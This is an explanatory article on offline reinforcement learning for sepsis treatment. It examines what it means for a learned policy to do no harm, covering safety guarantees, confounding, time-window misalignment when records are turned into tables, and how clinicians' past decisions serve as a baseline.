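# Guaranteeing that treatment policies learned from hospital records do no harm

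## What it means for a learned treatment policy to do no harm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which inflammation damages the body's own organs. Every few hours, a clinician treating sepsis in intensive care must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood, while too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs. A learned treatment policy is a rule for making such decisions that an algorithm derives from the records of past patients. Researchers have built many for sepsis, the best known being the AI Clinician (2018), and they usually offer some evidence that patients would do no worse under the rule than under ordinary care. How convincing that evidence is depends on what "no worse" means and on what must be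 true of the records for it to hold.

Sepsis is common, and doctors disagree about how to treat it. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* reports 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths worldwide, and says there is no consensus on when to give fluids and vasopressors or how much to give. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, report that experts still debate the best treatment after decades of research. A randomised trial can compare two or three strategies, but there are far more possible strategies than that. With 25 possible dose combinations every four hours, a stay of 13 intervals allows more than a billion billion sequences of treatment.

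In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, a program normally learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and adjusts. Levine, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this is often impractical and, in healthcare, dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from records of past decisions, so no patient receives a new treatment while it learns.

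Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set up the sepsis problem in a typical way. They used records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment, built from 47 measurements and background facts, grouped into four-hour intervals. The *action* is the treatment given in that interval, one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The *reward* is a number that scores an outcome. Here it is positive if the patient survives, negative if the patient dies, and zero at every step before the last. A *policy* gives, for each state, a treatment or the probability of each treatment. For instance, the policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies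 in sepsis* (2021) recommended no vasopressor and between 500 and 960 mL of fluid for one patient over four hours.

The *value* of a policy is the average total reward per patient if clinicians followed it. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and discounted the score by 5% for each four-hour step before the outcome. In their data 21% of patients died, so the average score before discounting is 79 − 21 = 58, and thirteen steps of discounting reduce it to about 30. That is the value of what clinicians actually did, the clinician baseline for judging a learned policy.

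### The guarantee

In most of this literature, a policy does no harm if it meets a condition of this form:

P(V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls a learned policy a safe policy improvement if V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ. V(new) is the value of the learned policy among real patients, which nobody can observe before clinicians use the policy. V(baseline) is the value of the clinicians' own decisions. The margin ζ (zeta) is the largest acceptable loss of value, similar to a non-inferiority margin in a clinical trial. The error rate δ (delta) is the largest acceptable chance that the loss exceeds ζ.

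Both numbers need to be translated into patient outcomes to be meaningful. On the scale Gottesman and colleagues used, one more death per 100 patients lowers a policy's value by about one point, so a margin of ζ = 2 would permit roughly two more deaths per 100.

The probability P describes uncertainty about the policy's value, which exists because the records cover a limited number of patients. It is not the chance that a given patient comes to harm. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines a safe algorithm as one that returns a policy below the required performance with probability at most δ. It adds that calling a particular policy safe expresses a belief based on the data and is "not a statement about the policy itself". With δ at 0.05, a research group that repeated the process on fresh samples of patients could get a substandard policy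 up to one time in twenty, with no way to tell which policy it was.

The guarantee is also relative to a baseline. A rule that copied clinicians exactly would meet it with ζ at zero, so meeting it is not evidence of benefit, and it is easier to meet when the baseline comes from poor care. Harm is "inherently relative", as *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) puts it, and anyone who claims to avoid it has to name the reference policy. In hospitals that policy is itself uncertain, because clinicians do not record the probability with which they would have chosen each dose. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities, whereas the algorithms that *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) starts from take them as known.

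### What the guarantee rests on

The error rate δ accounts for the limited number of patients, but not for bias in the records, which would be just as large in a database ten times the size. Researchers need further assumptions to infer what would happen under a new policy from what happened to past patients. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) lists these in their standard form: consistency, no interference between patients, sequential ignorability and positivity. For a guarantee to apply to care, the reward must also be worth maximising, and future conditions must resemble past ones.

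Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one the recorded treatment would produce if the policy called for it. The record therefore has to show what clinicians gave, when they gave it, and what they knew at the time. A blood result that reached the ward at noon cannot have guided a dose set at ten, so including it in the patient's state for that decision misrepresents what the clinician knew. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that an "action" in the data may be an order for a drug rather than its delivery. Broad dose categories also make the assumption less plausible, because 500 mL and 960 mL of fluid are different treatments with the same label. No interference means that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful wherever patients compete for the same nurses.

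Overlap, which statisticians call positivity, means that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the new policy recommends to similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on the sepsis data, which lacked overlap for the patients with the worst organ failure, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for them. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm scored aggressive treatment poorly. It ranked minimal treatment higher because the data included no untreated patients of the same severity to show that doing nothing is worse.

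*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) proves that if patients of a certain type never receive a strategy from the first decision onwards, the records leave their average outcome under it anywhere between the lowest and highest possible values. The range is narrower if the gap in the records begins only at a later decision. For survival, the full range is 0 to 100%. If such patients make up a tenth of those the policy would treat, its overall survival rate is uncertain by ten percentage points, before any statistical error. In practice, according to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), the problem appears when rules almost completely determine treatment or when a sequence of treatments is extremely rare. For example, it would appear in the records of a unit that always started a vasopressor below a set blood pressure.

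Sequential ignorability is the assumption that there are no unmeasured confounders, which are factors missing from the record that affected both the treatment chosen and the outcome. Suppose a clinician sees mottled skin, takes it as a sign of failing circulation and raises the vasopressor dose, and the patient dies. If the chart doesn't mention the skin, the drug looks more dangerous than it is. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check can establish that the data contain every confounder, and that the claim has to rest on knowledge of the disease.

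Researchers disagree about how safe it is to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner* defends the assumption because long-running datasets typically record rich information about each person, and describes it as widely accepted for such data. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), which studies sepsis, is much more cautious. It argues that causal researchers routinely run diagnostic checks on assumptions like these, while AI researchers working on offline reinforcement learning seldom do. For sepsis, the worry seems better founded than the defense because, as Zhao observes, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures only in part. Researchers who are unwilling to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding can instead assume a limit on its strength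 and check whether the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee also covers only the reward. A policy rewarded for lowering lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, could meet the guarantee while more patients died. Survival is the obvious alternative, but that reward comes only at the end, which slows learning, and it leaves out everything else patients care about. Some researchers therefore add intermediate rewards for improvement in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that intermediate rewards are sure to leave the best policy unchanged only if they equal the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the present one. The published sepsis rewards they examined did not have this form, so a policy trained on them may be the best available for SOFA scores but not for survival. Even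 a survival reward contains choices that nobody at the bedside made. With a 5% discount per step, for example, a patient who survives and leaves early scores higher than one who survives and leaves late.

Last, future patients have to be like past ones. Thomas and colleagues assume that the mix of patients and their response to treatment stay fixed, and say the guarantee is only approximate otherwise. Hospitals change their guidelines, staffing and drugs, and adopting a new policy is itself a change. Zhao points out that a policy far from past practice brings patients into states that the old records barely cover, so the policies with the largest predicted benefits tend to have the least evidence behind them.

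### Harm on average, to a subgroup and to an individual

Even where every assumption holds, a policy that is no worse on average can still harm some patients. Suppose that, compared with usual care, a new policy saves 3 more patients per 100 in a group that makes up 80% of patients, and loses 5 more per 100 among the rest. Across all patients, it saves 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 more lives per 100. With enough data, it would meet the guarantee even if no margin were allowed for worse average outcomes, although a fifth of patients belong to a group that would do better under usual care.

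Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, compared two variants of a nearly optimal policy in a sepsis simulator. The variant representing current practice was 15% less likely to use a mechanical ventilator, and the proposed policy was 20% less likely to use a vasopressor. The proposed policy did better on average however long the simulated treatment lasted, but simulated patients with diabetes did worse under it.

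Once a hospital has identified the harmed group, it can keep those patients on usual care. In the example above, applying the new policy only to the other 80% would raise the gain from 1.4 to 2.4 lives per 100. Finding the group is harder because small groups give noisy estimates. Keramati and colleagues therefore search for groups where the difference is both statistically reliable and large enough to matter to a clinician. Testing many groups also raises the chance of error. Thomas and colleagues warn that testing two policies on the same data can double the error rate. Similarly, testing ten subgroups at δ = 0.05 each carries up to a 50% chance of wrongly clearing the policy for at least one of them.

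A policy harms an individual patient if that patient's outcome is worse than it would have been under usual care. Nobody ever sees both outcomes. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that, except in degenerate cases, even data from a perfect randomised trial can therefore only bound the share of patients harmed. Suppose 80% of patients in both groups of the example survive under usual care. In the larger group, survival rises to 83% under the policy. The policy might save 3 patients in 100 and harm none, or it might save all 20 who would have died and kill 17 who would have lived. In the smaller group, survival falls to 75%, so between 5 and 25 of every 100 patients die who would have lived under usual care. Across both groups, Kallus's bounds put the share harmed between 1 and 18.6 per 100. More detailed information about patients would narrow the range.

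Some researchers want policies to limit this quantity directly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave it a formal causal definition and applied it to drug doses, using a model fitted to trial data. They found that choosing doses by average effect led to needlessly harmful ones, while their own criterion picked less harmful doses with no loss of efficacy. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions and notes that a treatment with the better average can still have a high harm rate if its effects vary widely from person to person. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, offer a method for a single yes-or-no treatment that keeps the probability of harming a new individual below a chosen level α. Nobody can observe the true harm rate, so such a guarantee has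 to hold in the worst case the data allow, which makes it restrictive. With α at 5%, it would rule out switching the whole of the larger group above, because the worst case is 13.6 harmed per 100 of all patients, even though the switch may harm none of them.

Others think individual harm is the wrong target. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, observe that doctors regard two treatments with equal average results as equally acceptable, even though some patients would do better on one and some on the other. A rule that counts a death caused by treatment as worse than a death from withholding it can also lead to more deaths. If a drug saves 8 patients in 100 and kills 5, and each death it causes counts double, following the rule means withholding the drug, and three more patients in every 100 die.

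Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that a hospital that switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms can end up with a treatment that is worse, by the same criterion, than the one it started with. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, but between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The hospital would still switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. This can happen only when outcomes are graded, for example by degree of drug resistance. If only survival counts, the comparison reduces to which treatment has the higher survival rate, and this cannot happen. The problem could arise for sepsis policies,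 which choose among 25 treatments and often have graded rewards.

Sarvet and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a worse expected outcome given everything relevant that is known about the patient. This is subgroup harm with the groups defined as finely as the evidence allows, and unlike individual harm, it can be detected by an experiment. In sepsis, a new policy does no harm by this definition if no group of patients that clinicians can distinguish at the bedside has a worse expected outcome than under usual care. Comparing the average outcomes under the two policies is not enough to establish this.

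## Turning hospital records into states, actions and time steps

An intensive-care record is a list of timestamped events, such as a blood pressure at 13:04, a lactate result at 13:40 and a change of infusion rate at 14:10. Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms need a table with one row per patient per time step, and a state and an action in each row. The choices researchers make when converting the list into this table determine which decision the policy learns to make.

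### From the chart to the table

Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, document the steps for 35,239 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston database. They first identify patients with sepsis, counting either antibiotics or a positive culture as a sign of infection. Sepsis begins when the patient's SOFA score rises at least two points above its baseline. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) requires antibiotics, a sample sent for culture, and a SOFA score of at least 2.

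Huang and colleagues then remove children, patients with implausible fluid records and patients who died shortly after admission, because an early death may mean that doctors had withdrawn treatment. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations* removes everyone whose treatment was withdrawn. This is reasonable because a death after withdrawal reveals little about the dose. But clinicians don't know in advance which patients will die early or have their treatment withdrawn, so a hospital that adopted the policy would also use it on patients like those excluded from the evidence for it.

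The length of the record also affects who counts as a survivor. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) followed patients for at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis and counted them as survivors if they were alive at discharge or when the record stopped, so a patient who died on the sixth day counts as a survivor. Mortality was 5.9% across their 18,377 stays, compared with 21% in the MIMIC data that Gottesman and colleagues used.

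Researchers then divide each patient's record into time steps. Huang and colleagues divide the period from 24 hours before the infection to 72 hours after it into four-hour steps and average each measurement within a step. The four-hour convention spread from the AI Clinician. Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps.

Many cells of the table are still empty because hospital staff don't measure every variable every four hours. Huang and colleagues carry the last value forward for a limited time, longer for stable quantities such as weight. They fill the remaining gaps by drawing a straight line between the values on either side if a variable is rarely missing, or by borrowing values from similar patients if it is missing more often. They drop variables missing more than 80% of the time.

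Filling a gap with a straight line between two measurements uses information from the future. Suppose a patient's heart rate was 120 before the gap and 90 after it. The line gives 105 at the midpoint, but a clinician at that moment could not have known about the 90, which may be a result of the treatment. Carrying the last value forward avoids this problem but treats an old measurement as current.

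The last step is to group the doses. Researchers convert different vasopressors to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, and different fluids to an equivalent volume of salt solution. Most then use the grid of five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reserves level 0 for no treatment and splits the remaining doses into quarters, so the boundaries depend on how the hospital's own clinicians dosed. Sun and Tang use fixed boundaries, which for fluids are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL over a four-hour window.

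Even with fixed boundaries, the dose level depends on how researchers summarise the window. Suppose a patient receives a vasopressor at 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute for 20 minutes and at 0.05 for the other 220. Sun and Tang record the highest dose in the window, which puts this patient at level 3. Huang and colleagues add up the whole dose, which averages 0.079 and would fall in level 1 on Sun and Tang's scale, so the same four hours of care would count as a different action under each method.

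### When the state contains the future

Each row now holds the average measurements and the total treatment for the same four hours. Taking the state and the action from the same row is a mistake, because the clinician chose the treatment at some point during those four hours, and the averages include measurements taken after it began.

A hypothetical patient illustrates the problem. The figures are mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Clinicians usually try to keep this pressure at 65 or above in septic shock.

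| Window | Hourly readings | Average | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 72, 70, 68, 66 | 69 | none |
| 12:00–16:00 | 58, 54, 72, 76 | 65 | started at 13:10 |
| 16:00–20:00 | 74, 75, 76, 75 | 75 | continued |

The pressure falls slowly through the morning and drops to 58 at noon. At 13:00 it is 54, and the clinician starts norepinephrine at 13:10. The pressure recovers to 72 by 14:00 and 76 by 15:00.

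In the middle row of the table, the state is a pressure of 65, the action is norepinephrine and the next state is a pressure of 75. An algorithm that learns from this row will treat 65 as the pressure at which clinicians start norepinephrine, but this clinician started it at 54. Half of the readings used to calculate the 65 came after the drug had begun to work. The row also understates the drug's effect. The pressure rose by 22 points within two hours of the decision, but the row shows a rise of only 10 because the starting state already includes most of the recovery.

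The resulting policy also cannot be used as intended. To choose treatment at noon for the next four hours, it needs the average pressure over those hours, which the hospital cannot calculate until 16:00. By then the patient's pressure is in the mid-seventies and norepinephrine is already running, but the state is still 65, the value at which the policy has learned to start the drug.

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo address this misalignment in *Off by a beat* (2025). Such an error can spread easily because many groups reuse the AI Clinician's data preparation.

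Shifting the actions by one row fixes this. Let o(k) be the summary of window k and u(k) the treatment given during that window. The faulty table pairs o(k) with u(k), and the corrected one pairs o(k) with u(k+1). For the patient above, the state at noon becomes a pressure of 69 with no vasopressor, and the action is the norepinephrine given between 12:00 and 16:00. Everything in that state was available before the treatment began. Each patient's last window has no following treatment to pair with, so a stay of 13 windows provides 12 decisions.

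The treatment from window k still belongs in the table as part of the patient's history. Sun and Tang use the shifted alignment and summarise past treatments along with past measurements. Pei and colleagues also choose the dose for the next four hours, and their state includes all the fluid the patient has received by the end of the current window. Without the shift, that total would include the dose the algorithm was supposed to choose.

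### What a window still hides

Shifting the actions removes the future information, but it distorts the data in another way when clinicians react quickly. In the corrected table, the patient above has a pressure of 69, receives norepinephrine and then has an average pressure of 65. The drug appears to have lowered the patient's blood pressure, when in fact clinicians gave it because the pressure had fallen to 54.

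Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in real records. They searched the records of 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions for glucose readings that prompted a dose change. They found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase, after a median of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a decrease or a stop, after a median of 8 minutes. When they divided the records into windows of one to four hours using the shifted alignment, more than 70% of these pairs came out in the wrong order, and the share grew with window width.

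Two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time, which explains the size of the effect. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, because a high and a low reading in the same window can average to a normal one.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed that averaging measurements over time windows can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. They simulated a measurement that responds to an action in a known way, and made the action more likely after low readings. They then averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the action's effect from the averages, treating every other feature of the simulation as known. With windows of 20 and 25 steps, part of the estimated effect had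 the wrong sign. When the action did not depend on the readings, all the estimates were accurate.

Schulam and Saria describe the problem as a form of confounding. The clinician reacts to individual readings, and those readings also predict what happens next. Once an analyst replaces them with an average, the individual readings act as an unmeasured confounder. The analyst can avoid this because the readings are still in the original record.

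### A simulated trial

Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes to test whether these distortions cause harm. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for testing automated insulin delivery. The simulator moves in ten-minute steps, and the researchers changed it so that the time between dosing decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. A program trained to a good but imperfect standard chose the doses in place of a clinician, producing ten million steps of records.

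The researchers prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the original decision times, one treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and the other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms on each version: behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded decisions, and two widely used offline methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. They then tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used in training.

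With the original decision times, both offline methods did substantially better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original data. The score reflected time spent in a healthy glucose range, with a large penalty if glucose became so extreme that the simulation had to stop. When behavioural cloning learned from windowed data, nearly every simulated episode ended early because of extreme glucose, even though a policy that copies clinicians ought to be the safest choice.

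A researcher with access only to the records would have missed this. Frost and colleagues also estimated each policy's results with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a model of the future reward expected under a fixed policy. On the windowed data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The policies had learned actions that looked good only because the windows had distorted the records, and FQE was fitted to the same records. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on the data with the original decision times.

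The trial is good evidence that the usual checks can miss a serious failure, but the size of the effect may be different in sepsis. Decision times in the simulator were random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Decisions also came at most two hours apart, so the four-hour policies never ran on the schedule they had learned. This mismatch caused some of the harm, and the trial cannot separate that from the harm done by averaging. But a hospital would have the same mismatch unless its staff changed doses only every four hours.

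This matters because most researchers test policies only on past records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. In 43, the researchers had resampled the data into regular intervals, and in 45 they had evaluated their policies only on past records.

### Shorter steps, or none

The simplest response is to use shorter time steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC patients, using the same learning method and scaling dose levels to the step length. They also tested each policy on data prepared at the other step sizes, so that policies with different steps could be compared on the same test. They scored policies by the estimated percentage of patients who survive, which was 94.1% for clinicians.

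On four-hour test data, the step size made almost no difference, with all four policies scoring between 94.4 and 94.9. On hourly data, the one-, two-, four- and eight-hour policies scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3. After reweighting, however, the four-hour policy's score was based on the equivalent of only about 26 patients, out of some 2,750 in the test set. When Sun and Tang used a neural network instead of a nearest-neighbour method to model clinicians' choices during training, the eight-hour policy moved from last place to first, but that result was also based on the equivalent of very few patients.

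Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, provided the model of clinicians' choices stayed fixed. The evidence is weak, because most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty around them. All the scores are also estimates from windowed records, the kind of evidence that proved misleading in the diabetes trial. The comparison does show that step size can change which policy looks best.

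Shorter steps also make a policy's value harder to estimate. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions at four-hour steps and 80 at one-hour steps. More decisions give a policy more chances to depart from what clinicians did, so fewer past patients received treatment similar to what it would have chosen, and the estimate becomes noisier.

Another option is to fit the windows to the hospital's routine. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied the daily decision whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid. Most of their windows run from 6 a.m. to 6 a.m., because doctors usually make this decision on ward rounds shortly afterwards. They pair each treatment with the state from the previous window. This suits a decision that doctors make once a day, but vasopressor doses in septic shock don't follow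 a daily timetable.

Semi-Markov models don't use fixed windows. In the standard model, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(s′), and every step is treated as equally long. In a semi-Markov model, the value is ρ + γᵏV(s′), where k is the time until the next decision and ρ is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. A dose kept constant for six hours is one decision, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.99⁶, or about 0.94.

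Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, applied this to dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using trial records of 28,444 patients. Clinic visits were one day to three months apart, averaging 23 days. Dividing the records into daily steps turned an average gap into one real decision followed by 22 days of apparent decisions to keep the dose the same, and the resulting policy mostly recommended no change. The semi-Markov policy recommended increases and decreases in a pattern closer to the clinicians' own. This makes it more plausible, but is not evidence that patients would do better.

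Semi-Markov models are still rare in this field. Only one of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review explicitly modelled irregular decision times. These models also require researchers to know when clinicians made each decision. A chart records when a nurse changed an infusion, but often not when a doctor checked the patient and chose to leave the infusion unchanged, so the data undercount decisions to do nothing.

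A safety guarantee depends on all of these choices, because researchers calculate both V(new) and V(baseline) from the prepared table. If they have not shifted the actions, V(new) is the value of a rule that no clinician can follow, because it requires knowing the next four hours in advance. If they have shifted the actions but kept four-hour averages, V(new) is the value of choosing treatment once every four hours from a summary, while the clinicians in the records were reacting within minutes. The error rate δ does not allow for either problem, so a guarantee computed on misaligned data may be mathematically correct but apply to a different decision from the one clinicians face.

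## Clinicians' past decisions as the baseline

A claim that a policy does no worse than "the clinician" can refer to any of four baselines: what happened to the patients in the records, a statistical model of the treatments they received, a treatment guideline, or current care at the hospital that wants to use the policy. Their values can differ by more than the margin ζ, so a policy can meet the guarantee against one baseline and fail it against another.

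Recorded outcomes are the easiest baseline to measure, because researchers can count deaths without modeling how clinicians chose treatments. Gottesman and colleagues could therefore estimate the value of the clinicians' policy with high confidence, while their estimates for other policies varied widely. Recorded outcomes also reflect everything the clinicians knew, including what they never wrote down. They support a comparison with past care for patients like those in the database.

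A statistical model of clinicians' treatment choices, usually called a behaviour model, gives the probability of each dose for each recorded state. Researchers need one for importance sampling, which reweights past patients by how likely the new policy was to choose the treatment they received, and for algorithms that fall back on clinicians' usual choices where data are sparse. The model only approximates clinicians' decisions and may perform worse than they did, so a policy that outperforms the model may not outperform the clinicians.

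A guideline is a written rule, such as starting norepinephrine when mean arterial pressure falls below 65. Clinicians often depart from guidelines, so the average outcome in the records doesn't measure how well following a guideline would work. Researchers have to estimate that with the same methods and assumptions they use for a learned policy. Comparing the two estimates shows whether the learned policy would beat strict adherence to the guideline, which may be better or worse than what clinicians do. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) uses "current standard of care" only for the decisions clinicians actually made, and distinguishes it from baselines that use only recorded facts.

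The policy would replace the hospital's current care, so comparing the two matters most to future patients. Records from Boston cannot provide that comparison, so the hospital needs its own recent outcomes or, better, a trial in which some of its patients continue to receive usual care.

### Fitting a model of clinicians' choices

The simplest behaviour model is a table of counts. If 200 patients passed through a state and 30 of them received a certain dose, the model gives that dose a probability of 15%. When states are so detailed that few patients share one, researchers can count the treatments given to the most similar patients (the nearest-neighbour method) or train a neural network to predict the dose.

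Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what clinicians did. For example, if it gives a group of patients a 20% chance of receiving a dose, about 20% of them should have received it. A model can predict the most common dose correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives that dose a 99% chance when clinicians chose it 70% of the time.

Importance sampling divides by these probabilities, so small errors in them matter. If clinicians gave a dose to 10% of similar patients and the model estimates 5%, each patient who received it gets twice the weight they should. The errors also multiply over a stay, so a model that understates every probability by a tenth makes a patient's weight almost four times too large after 13 decisions. Some estimators cancel an error that is the same for all patients, but not one that varies between patients.

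In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that in a simple simulated navigation task, an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%. They then fitted four kinds of model to sepsis records. For the sickest patients, with SOFA scores of 14 or more, the neural network placed 43% of its probability on the wrong doses, against 20% for a nearest-neighbour model. For the least sick, the figures were 21% and 13%. The models were therefore least reliable for the sickest patients, who have the most at stake and are also the smallest group.

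That comparison favours the nearest-neighbour model, because the target probabilities came from nearest neighbours in a separate set of patients. A second test did not have this problem. Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups, used one group's records to estimate the average reward in the other, and compared the estimate with the actual average. With random groups, the mean squared error was 2.48 for the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 for the neural network. When one group consisted only of patients who never received a vasopressor, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. The choice of behaviour model made almost no difference when the estimator also used a model of future rewards, because most of the error then came from the reward model.

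A fitted model can even be more useful than the true probabilities. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that importance sampling was often more accurate with a model fitted to the same data than with the policy that had generated the data. Suppose clinicians treat half of all patients of a certain kind but, by chance, treated 56 of the 100 in the records. Dividing by the observed 0.56 instead of the true 0.50 corrects for the chance excess. Researchers can also calibrate the importance weights directly. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calibration reduced the average error in estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on one non-medical benchmark and from 0.176 to 0.110 on another.

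Hanna and colleagues also found that a model which uses the patient's history as well as the current state can reduce the error further in large samples. Differences between clinicians are another reason to use the history in hospitals. Suppose half the clinicians in a unit always choose a high dose, the other half always choose a low one, and each patient has one clinician throughout. A model that uses only the patient's current condition gives each dose a 50% chance at every step. It therefore gives a run of 13 high doses a probability of 1 in 8,192, although half of the patients had one. A model that also uses the previous dose correctly predicts every dose after the first.

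Reducing the model to the single most common dose in each state makes the problem worse. Gottesman and colleagues tried this and found that only 167 of 3,855 test patients had received the most common dose at every step. Those patients stayed for an average of 6 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. So even a policy built to follow clinicians' habits as closely as possible may match the complete treatment of very few patients, who are not typical.

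### When a perfect copy does harm

Good calibration is no protection if clinicians used facts missing from the record. In a hypothetical example, a drug treats a condition that is severe in half of patients. Clinicians can see which patients have the severe form, but the record does not include severity.

| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the drug | 50% | 10% | 30% |
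| Deaths with the drug | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| Share whom clinicians treat | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Deaths under clinicians | 41% | 10.2% | 25.6% |
| Deaths under a perfect copy | 45% | 11% | 28% |

In the record, all these patients look alike, and half of them received the drug. The behaviour model gives each patient a 50% chance of treatment and is perfectly calibrated. A policy that follows the model treats half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones, and 2.4 more patients in every 100 die.

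Importance sampling would not reveal the harm. The copy gives each treatment the same probability as the behaviour model does, so every patient has a weight of 1, and the estimated death rate under the copy is the recorded 25.6%. The copy therefore appears to meet the guarantee with no margin. A policy chosen for its apparent benefit could do even worse. In the records, 37.2% of treated patients and 14% of untreated patients died, so never giving the drug appears to cut the death rate to 14%, when it would actually raise it to 30%.

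The extra deaths under a policy that copies clinicians' past decisions equal the covariance between a patient's chance of treatment and the benefit of treatment, among patients who look alike in the record. Copying does harm when unrecorded knowledge led clinicians to treat the patients who gained most. If that knowledge led them to treat patients who gained less, the copy would do better than they did.

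The drug in the table helps severe patients and harms mild ones. *Lack of evidence for qualitative treatment by disease severity interactions* (2005), which concerns severe sepsis, describes such reversals as "probably rare". Copying clinicians can do harm even without a reversal. If the drug instead cut deaths among mild patients from 10% to 9%, 25.45% of patients would die under the clinicians and 27.25% under the copy. Treating everyone would then be better than either, with 24.5% of patients dying. In the original example, 26% die if everyone is treated, and no rule that uses only the record can match the clinicians.

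There is evidence that clinicians use information of this kind. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors either admitted or sent home. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to a standard risk score and tested whether swapping the decisions within each pair would change their accuracy. If doctors had no useful information beyond the nine inputs, swaps should increase accuracy about as often as they reduce it. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions less accurate and 2 would have made them more accurate.

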